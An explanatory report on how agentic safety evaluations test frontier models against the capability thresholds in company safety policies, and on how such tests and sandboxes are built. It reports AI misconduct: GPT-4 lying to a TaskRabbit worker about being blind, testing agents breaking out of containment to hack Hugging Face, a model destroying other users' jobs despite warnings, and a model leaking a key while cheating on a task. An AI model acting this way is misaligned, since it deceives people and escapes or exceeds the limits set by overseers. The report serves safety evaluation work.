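# Agentic safety evaluation and the capability thresholds of frontier AI policies

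## What agentic safety evaluations test and why they exist

An agentic safety evaluation tests what an AI model gets done when it can act. A tester gives the model a goal, some software tools and a budget of time or money, then checks what has changed in the computer system it worked on. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, run these tests largely to meet commitments in their published safety policies. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. These abilities include breaking into computer networks, helping to make biological weapons and automating AI research. The tests help establish whether a model has reached a threshold. Developers do most of the testing themselves, but government institutes and METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing AI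 agents, also do some.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program called a harness (or scaffold), which gives the model instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, such as a request to run a command, open a web page or edit a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In this loop, the model chooses actions, sees their results and continues until it stops or its budget runs out.

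Suppose a model is told to find the wettest month in a folder of rainfall records and write the answer in a new file. The model first outputs a request to list the folder. The harness runs the command and returns three file names, one for each year. The model then requests the contents of all three. Two open, but the last returns an error because it is compressed. Nothing in the instructions covers compressed files, but the error message is now in the model's input, and the model requests a command that unpacks the file. It then writes and runs a short program that adds up the daily readings for each month. The program prints "October 2021". The model requests a new file containing those words and finishes with a message that contains no tool request, which the harness treats as the end of the run.

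A model that answers once and stops would have failed at the error, but an agent can recover because each action depends on the result of the previous one. For the same reason, an early mistake can spoil every later step.

Careful testers check the result of an agent's work instead of relying on its closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript, meaning the full record of the run, may end with a statement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also points out that testing an agent tests the model and the harness together. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or a clumsy harness, and testers cannot tell which from the score alone.

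A model can know how to do a task and still fail to carry it out. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview about early tests of OpenAI's model GPT-4, Beth Barnes recalled that the model could write a fairly detailed plan for a phishing campaign, in which a scammer emails victims a link to a fake website. But when carrying out the plan, it would send the email before it had built the website, a mistake that a written exam on phishing would have missed.

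Testers run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems, though this containment can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated it on an unauthorized shared message board.

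### Capability, conduct and safeguards

People who ask whether an agent is safe may be asking about its capability, its conduct or its safeguards. Capability is what the model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. Conduct is what the model does when it is free to act, including on ordinary work where nobody wants any harm. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop people from misusing dangerous capabilities, and evaluators test how well they work.

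Ability, conduct and safeguards each call for their own tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers only ability. It expressly excludes the effectiveness of new safeguards and the alignment of models, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. The version of the model tested can also differ. To measure ability, a developer may use a safeguards-off model, which has no refusal training or filters. Tests of conduct and safeguards only make sense on a version that people will actually use.

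The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, is only a partial measure of its safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that attempts to get the model to cooperate with misuse succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and that it did not refuse legitimate requests any more often. (A system card is a developer's report on one model's abilities, conduct and safeguards.) Yet the new model could also find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks, and Anthropic kept it from general release largely for that reason. Refusal training had not removed this ability, which was still available to anyone who persuaded the model to help or stole a copy and retrained it.

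The same number does not measure how a model carries out the requests it accepts. A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job on a server because it had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model ended the job in a way that also took down every similar evaluation for all users. A refusal test would still record that the model correctly accepted a harmless request.

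Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably carried the greatest alignment-related risk. These judgements can both be true because a more capable agent gets harder jobs, wider access and less supervision, so its lapses do more damage even though they are rarer. Evaluators therefore need separate tests of an agent's conduct, but the results mean little without a measure of its capability as well.

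A refusal rate is most informative about safeguards, but it covers only one layer of them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's defences against cyber misuse were software that monitors the model's internal activity and access limited to a short list of vetted partners. The rate also reflects only the requests that testers thought to try. As Barnes noted, testers can try far fewer prompts than the public will, and a model that recognises a test could give whatever answers get it released.

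### The 2023 tests of GPT-4

Agentic testing for dangerous abilities took shape in early 2023 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Barnes led a team called ARC Evals. OpenAI and Anthropic let the team examine GPT-4 and Claude as an outside evaluator. The team mainly tested for autonomous replication, which meant checking whether a model could copy itself to a new server, earn money to pay for hosting and keep going without human help. Barnes said they focused on this ability because the harm from most technologies is limited by the need for a person to decide each time to use them, and an agent that seeks power and runs without a person lacks that limit. The team assumed the worst case, in which no human tried to stop the model.

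Its method has stayed in use longer than the models it tested. The testers identified the easiest way an AI system might take over, picked out the hardest steps and turned them into tasks, such as using a credit card to set up a server that runs a copy of the model. When the model failed and a slightly different tool seemed likely to get it past the obstacle, they supplied the tool and tried again.

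In one run that became famous, the agent needed an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. GPT-4 could not process images in this set-up, so its instructions were to hire a person through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. ARC Evals supplied a login, a false name and a debit card with $250. The team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out the model's written commands by clicking or typing, then sent back the text of the page.

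METR's *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces the record. The model tried to type an email address into a field that did not exist, got an error, then clicked on the login link and succeeded. It advertised the job for $20, and the worker it hired created the account. Logging in then brought up another CAPTCHA. The model proposed handing the puzzle to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher replaced that step with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then got the worker to solve a first puzzle. When it came back with a second, the worker laughed and asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the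 time the model returned with the answer, and the researcher ended the run.

The model came up with the lie itself, but it achieved less than the popular story suggests, because a person supplied the decisive idea and the agent never got into the account. ARC Evals deliberately allowed such hints to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. It dropped them in its later, fuller study, where people stepped in only to get past refusals. The 2023 tests could also have understated GPT-4's abilities, because the team could not fine-tune it, or train it further on the tasks. Instead, they corrected some of its mistakes by hand to estimate what fine-tuning would have achieved. OpenAI's system card reported the conclusion that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of replicating autonomously. The word "probably" was about right, since the work was preliminary and could have either overstated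 or understated the model's abilities.

### From tests to policies

A finding like that is of limited use unless someone has decided beforehand what would follow from the opposite finding. Responsible scaling policies, an idea ARC Evals developed the same year, were meant to do this. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023), published while METR was still called ARC Evals, describes a document in which a developer states what level of AI capability its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or making them more capable. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Version 1.0, in force from 19 September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet its own safety requirements (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic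 developed the policy's tests for autonomous replication in consultation with ARC Evals.

Part of the case for such policies was that people who thought AI extremely dangerous and people who thought it too early to worry could both support them, since development would stop if tests found dangerous abilities and otherwise continue. METR made this argument on the condition that the evaluations be sufficiently accurate, and the argument depends almost entirely on that condition. The science was very new, and nobody could promise tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

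Another worry was that careful companies would slow down while careless ones kept going. METR proposed an escape clause that would let a developer keep scaling if it believed the risk from its competitors was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other remedies, provided it openly declared that its own scaling was no longer safe. This makes a policy easier to adopt, but it also makes the promise to pause depend on the company's opinion of its rivals. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

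Barnes wanted companies to test before building a much larger model, not only before releasing one, arguing that internal use could be almost as risky as public use. Events have supported that view. An early version of Mythos Preview took down those evaluation jobs while Anthropic staff were using it internally. It was also the first model that Anthropic put through a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, and the company says the review missed the most concerning behaviour.

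The policies nevertheless spread quickly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, from developers including Google DeepMind, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds. They most often covered biological weapons, cyber attack and automated AI research. Only some covered autonomous replication, which was the initial focus of testing. Parts of these policies have since moved into regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds, and signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting measurable risk tiers.

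As of late 2026, leading developers routinely use agentic tests to assess new frontier models, and the strongest models pass many of the tests that earlier ones failed. Test results can also influence decisions beyond what the policies require. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the cyber skills the model had shown, although its scaling policy did not require it to do so.

### Who runs the tests

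Developers are best placed to test their models because they have the versions without safeguards and can run tests during training. But they also have a conflict of interest, since they decide what the results mean for a product they want to sell. Outside testers exist partly to offset this conflict.

ARC Evals left ARC to become an independent nonprofit and took the name METR. It now does much more than test models before release. In March 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

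Governments have set up their own testing bodies, and the best known is the UK AI Security Institute. It and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, partly with tasks METR had written, as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy noted. Anthropic gave several outside groups, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview to test for risks involving cyber attack, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation.

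External evaluators depend on the access and time a developer grants them. One external test asked Mythos Preview to rediscover five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning problem. It found four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic presented the result as a lower bound on what the model could do, because the experiments took a long time to run and the testers had very little time.

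## Turning a written threshold into a test

A capability threshold starts as a sentence or two in a company's policy. Before testers can use it, someone has to choose tasks that represent it and decide what score counts as reaching it. Their freedom in making these choices depends on the policy's wording, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds quite differently.

### The thresholds in force

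Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns novel weapons. Of the other two thresholds, one covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out disastrous sabotage, and the other covers the automation of research.

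Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold about three months after adopting it. In the February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reached the threshold if it significantly helped threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Testers would have had to work out what significant help means for people who already have experts. Since May, a model has reached the threshold if it would let a well-resourced team design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The new version also lowers the required damage to a level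 comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It is easier to test, because a tester can set the model a design problem and compare its answer with a specialist's.

None of the four thresholds covers cyber attacks, so the policy had no threshold for the cyber skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly amplifies existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

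In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone.

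OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this leaves out dangers that nobody has yet named or learned to measure. That is true, but any policy that relies on tests will have the same gap. OpenAI also lists abilities that it studies without setting thresholds, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and autonomous replication.

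The framework dates from December 2023, and its current levels come from the second version, released in April 2025. That revision removed the low and medium levels and dropped political persuasion. It also loosened the release rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. Now it may release a High model with adequate safeguards, and it may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them. Before lowering them, OpenAI must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

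Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, centres on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts. The September 2025 version covered weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, along with models that might undermine human control. The company has since added tracked capability levels for abilities it monitors but does not treat as critical.

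| Policy | What it covers | How precise the wording is | What crossing a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research. No cyber threshold | Mostly qualitative. Footnotes specify the people and weapons in the novel-weapons threshold, and automated research has some numbers | Planned protections and a published risk analysis. A delay only under conditions that depend on competitors |
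| OpenAI, version 2 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Mostly qualitative, with preset test scores as warning signs | High: security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release in biology and cyber. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, critical levels | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber attack; manipulation; AI research; loss of human control | Mostly qualitative, tied to expected severe harm, with preset alert scores | Security measures, and an internally approved argument that the model is safe enough for general release |

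The halt in OpenAI's row looks like the strictest consequence in the table, and in August 2026 the company came close to having to apply it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It tightened its security controls and paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet them, which is much less than halting development. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and that the new controls were the safeguards the framework called for. But it had also told readers of the framework to expect a revision before any model reached that level. Eleven days after the announcement, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the revision was under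 way. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and classed it as its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. At the end of that month, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify the safety documentation it wanted before training runs continue.

### From a harm to a score

Turning a threshold into a test takes four steps. The evaluator describes the threat model, finds what currently stops the attacker or the model, chooses tasks that stand in for those obstacles, and sets the score that will trigger action. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", such as by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI's framework gives no scores for this level, so the scenario and numbers below are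 invented to show the reasoning.

**Threat model.** Suppose the attackers are criminal groups with ordinary technical skills who break into mid-sized companies, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. If each successful attack costs the victim and its customers $10 million, then 20,000 successes would do $200 billion of damage, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Because the danger comes from repeating a fairly ordinary attack many times, testing whether a model can invent a brilliant new technique against a military network would be the wrong test for this threat.

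Criminals can already buy the software that encrypts files, and copying it costs nothing. But a break-in also requires someone to find a way into the network, gain wider privileges, move between machines without setting off alarms and reach the backups. If this takes a skilled person a week and works one time in twenty, 20,000 successes need 400,000 attempts, or nearly 7,700 years of skilled work. The need for all this labour now protects most companies. A model that answers questions about hacking saves a little of it, while an agent that runs the whole operation could replace nearly all of it, so evaluating this threat requires testing an agent.

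The evaluator now needs a task that an agent can pass only by doing the work the criminals lack the people to do. A reasonable choice is a simulated network (a cyber range) modeled on a mid-sized company's, with up-to-date software, a few configuration mistakes and ordinary monitoring. The agent starts with one employee's login and must take control of the backup server. Every simplification removes part of the threat model. For example, if the evaluator switches off the monitoring to save effort, a high score no longer shows that the agent can avoid detection.

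Testing each skill separately takes fewer resources, but averaging the results can hide the weak skill that limits an attack. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra sets of short challenges before judging its overall ability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion, about the same as its predecessor. If evasion is what holds attackers back, the model's strength in the other two skills adds little to the risk.

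For this threat model, the trigger score should be about 5%, because the criminals can live with one success in twenty attempts as long as attempts are cheap. A 50% trigger would miss agents that fail most of the time but are still dangerous. An agent with a true success rate of 5% has about a 36% chance of failing twenty runs in a row (0.95^20), so the evaluator needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The trigger should also include a price limit, because an agent that uses $50,000 of computing per attempt would leave the criminals short of money instead of skill.

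OpenAI's Critical level would need a different test, because one working attack on a hardened power grid could be a catastrophe. The evaluator should make the targets as hard to attack as possible and treat a single success as cause for alarm.

Evaluators should decide what score counts as reaching a threshold before they see any results. Otherwise, people who want to release the model can decide afterwards that the test was too easy, and they will often partly believe it. OpenAI sets such scores in advance for its automated tests and calls them indicative thresholds. A model that reaches one has not necessarily crossed the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence. It can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as testing by human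 experts or laboratory work by outsiders. OpenAI's leadership can then approve or reject the group's recommendations. Google DeepMind also sets alert scores that prompt a closer assessment.

Even careful testers may disagree about what a word in a threshold means. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "hardened" systems and targets, and OpenAI decided that Astra qualified as Critical. The two findings are compatible if a target can be hardened without being fully hardened, but OpenAI's framework does not define the difference. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a company in a hurry could have used the same definition and Irregular's finding to argue for High.

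### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied each threshold to a package of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds for the ASL-2 protections to be adequate, or one that had passed a threshold if the stricter ASL-3 protections were in place. Its 2023 promise to pause if its protections fell behind still applied.

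Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic kept a table of thresholds but now lists, for each one, what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It replaced yes-or-no verdicts on each level with a risk report, published every three to six months, that assesses abilities, threat models and protections together and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A separate roadmap sets safety goals, which the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The ASL names are now mainly labels for protections already in use.

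Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If a model crosses Anthropic's research-automation threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold the model back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. It will also hold back such a model if every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In other cases it is free to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

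One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change concerned testing. The company had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it would be able to show governments and rivals clearly that a danger had arrived. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. In the meantime, it activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025.

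Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness, and that some of the protections it had imagined for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but it argues that this would have defeated the purpose. It adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

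The main objection is that Anthropic gave up the pause before it had required much sacrifice, though a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is hard. ASL-3 proved manageable, and the company rewrote the policy before it reached the levels where compliance might not be. The remaining conditions also leave out what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. METR's 2023 escape clause covered that case too, but only for developers who openly declared their own scaling unsafe. Anthropic has kept a weaker version of that requirement. It undertakes to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

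Dropping the yes-or-no question also removes a clear signal. When a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, journalists, legislators and its own staff know to ask what it will do next. A series of risk reports could describe slowly rising danger without ever giving them an occasion to ask. Anthropic's experience in biology supports its point about ambiguity well, but that point is a better argument for changing the tests than for dropping the pause, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could still promise to pause until it can.

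### Numbers and judgement

Anthropic's record shows that a numeric rule makes breaches easy to detect when the quantity can be measured. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The delay was trivial, but anyone could have detected it by checking the dates. The company also admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to establish a required six-fold scaling buffer, a safety margin between the tested model and a threshold. The six-fold figure was a problem because nobody knew how to measure the margin confidently. Anthropic dropped the figure and extended the interval between evaluations to six months, saying that the short deadline had led to rushed work.

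A precise trigger can also work as designed and still measure the wrong thing. The first version of Anthropic's policy required stronger protections once a model showed certain abilities to replicate and survive on its own. A year later, Anthropic concluded that abilities at the level it had first specified did not call for those protections, and it turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further evaluation. It also stopped naming its tests in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

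That change let Anthropic's staff use better tests as they became available, but it also left more to their interpretation. By February 2026 the company had acknowledged that it had to rely on assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out one of its research thresholds. Google DeepMind has made a similar change in cybersecurity. In early 2025 one of its critical levels referred to help that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The version published that September refers instead to help sufficient to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The later wording is closer to what people fear, but an outsider would find it much harder to prove that a model had met it.

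About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its policy, but the review covers only procedure. A reviewer can confirm that a risk report appeared on time and went to the right people. Separate external reviewers judge whether the report's conclusion was right. The policy requires their review when a report on the most capable models is heavily redacted, or when the company's independent trust asks for it.

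OpenAI's arrangement, in which a preset score prompts a judgement, is probably the most sensible of the designs, but outsiders cannot check a score they have not seen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the document contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for them in system cards, which come out with the model. The critic concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publishing each trigger score before testing begins and explaining in writing whenever its leaders decide that a model which reached the score has not crossed the threshold. It could still reject the result of a bad test, and outsiders could see how often it did so.

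## Building the tasks and a contained environment with tools and internet access

A trigger score is meaningful only if evaluators build tasks that measure the right ability and an environment where an agent can attempt them safely. Mistakes in a task distort the score, while mistakes in the environment can let an agent reach other people's computers. Testers also often run these agents with reduced safeguards. Environment mistakes and reduced safeguards both contributed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

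### Making a task

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can speed up slow software. The tester gives the agent a folder with some sample data, a page of instructions and a program that matches customers' payments to invoices. The instructions are to write a version that runs at least ten times faster and gives the same output. When the agent finishes, a scoring program the agent has never seen runs the new version on different data, compares its output with the original's and measures how long it takes.

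The task is self-contained, because everything the agent needs is in the folder. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR builds its tasks this way so that they are fair to both agents and people. It hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, mainly to time them, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. A person who could also phone the program's owner would have an easier task than the agent, so comparing the two would mean little.

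An agent that could read the scoring program might write code that recognises the test data and prints stored answers, so testers keep the scorer out of the sandbox. They still have to tell the agent everything the scorer checks. If the scorer rejected programs that use too much memory but the instructions did not mention memory, an agent could follow its instructions exactly and still fail.

Pass-or-fail scoring gives zero both to an agent that made the program nine times faster and to one that broke it. The scorer can instead give partial credit, by reporting the speed-up in this task or by awarding points for milestones in a longer one. On the simulated company network described earlier, an agent might earn points for gaining wider privileges and for reaching a second machine before it got to the backup server. Testers could then see that one model got further than the last even though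 both failed. But they should keep these points out of the trigger score, because an agent that stops one step short has not taken the backups. Milestone scoring can also penalise an agent for finding a shorter route that the task's author had not thought of.

Trial runs by people catch faults that a task's author has missed. Someone attempting the payments task might ask whether the order of two same-day payments matters, which could lead the author to notice that the scorer needlessly requires one order. When METR revised its main set in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks behind its earlier published results and changed the definitions of another 40, nearly a third of the set in total. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, these tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. Long tasks are harder to try out because each trial occupies an expert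 for a day or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

Testers also have to keep the tasks private. If a solution appears on the public web, developers may collect it as training data for later models, which can then recall the answer. Testing a company's model also means sending the task to the provider's servers. For its private tasks, METR requires "zero data retention", meaning the provider keeps no copy.

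All this makes the tasks tidier than most paid work, which rarely comes with complete instructions or a result that a program can score. In METR's tests, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) for coding agents. OpenAI chose its 500 problems by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older set. Each problem came from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The agent got the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and had to fix the bug. Hidden tests then checked that the bug was gone and that everything else still worked.

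SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months as a measure of frontier coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests were too narrow. One problem was to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation, but its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for more than the description covered. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked for two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

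The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the other 362 are probably flawed less often. But the audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the tests caused at least some of that slowness.

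Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added a parameter of that name at about that time. Those 31 problems are worth about six percentage points, as much as the best score had risen in half a year, though the model may have solved a few of them by fair guesswork. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their repairs, and Gemini could recite a repair when given only the problem's reference number.

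Narrow tests make leaked answers more valuable, because a model that has seen the original repair knows which name the tests require. Models then start to rank higher for having seen the benchmark. Both faults matter for capability thresholds because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous coding under its Preparedness Framework, and faulty tests can hide real progress while leaked answers can create the appearance of it.

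OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. It also wants more benchmarks that experts write privately and trained people grade. That is probably right, but private tasks are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could verify OpenAI's examples of bad tests because the tests were public, while outsiders could miss the same faults in a company's private tasks for years.

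### How much of the internet to allow

The payments task needs no network, but other tasks need documentation, extra software or a website to act on, so testers have to decide how much of the internet the agent can reach.

| Access | Realism | Leaked answers | Repeatability | Danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low for tasks that involve research or online services | Only what the model remembers from training | High | Low while the sandbox holds |
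| Recorded or simulated internet | Moderate, since sites respond only as the builders planned | Testers can remove answers beforehand | High | Low while the sandbox holds |
| Approved list of sites | Good for ordinary software work | Possible if an approved site holds answers | Moderate, since sites change | Moderate, since an approved site may lead to others |
| Live access | Highest | The agent can search for answers and for the scorer's code | Low | High |

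Live internet access makes a run hard to repeat. Repeating the 2023 GPT-4 test, for example, would have involved a different TaskRabbit worker and CAPTCHA. The danger in that test was small because a researcher carried out every action by hand, but nobody can do that for the thousands of runs in a modern evaluation.

A recorded internet avoids these problems by giving every agent the same saved pages. Testers can add simulated services, such as an email server with invented users, so that the agent has something to act on. Building this environment takes a lot of work, and the builders have to guess which pages and services an agent will try to use. When the agent requests a page that nobody saved, it gets an error that a real user would not see, which may reveal that it is in a test.

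An approved list of services is often a sensible compromise for ordinary coding tasks. But each approved service has its own connections, so an agent can reach beyond the list if it can get a permitted server to fetch a page or store a message for it. For a model with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards, testers should start with no access or a simulated internet, and use live access only when the threat model can't be tested any other way.

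### Running the agents and stopping them

Evaluation software starts the agents, passes their tool requests to the sandbox and sends the results to the scorer. Many testers use Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect for the January 2026 revision and ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. Two of the five scored significantly higher under Vivaria, apparently because its harness suited them slightly better. The differences almost disappeared on the revised tasks. Changing the software is therefore a small source of error, but testers comparing a new model with an old one should still run both on the same system.

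The software should create a new machine from a fixed template for each attempt and delete it afterwards. METR runs every task six times, and it learns little from the sixth attempt if the agent can find files left from the fifth. The machine is usually a container or a virtual machine. Containers use few computing resources and start quickly, but they share the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine has its own, which makes it harder to escape and a better choice for hacking tests.

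Agents often need passwords or access keys. Testers should issue ones that work only for the test and expire when it ends, because an agent that finds a person's real key may use it or expose it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access key in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task.

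The log should record every action and its result, and the agent should be unable to edit it. Limits on time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) end an ordinary run. Testers also need an emergency stop that halts the model and cuts its connections. The stop has to work at night and across thousands of runs at once, so testers should rehearse using it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

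ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. In early July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that was unusually persistent. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It did not give the agents internet access or a way to communicate with one another, but it let them download software from an internal server that could reach the internet.

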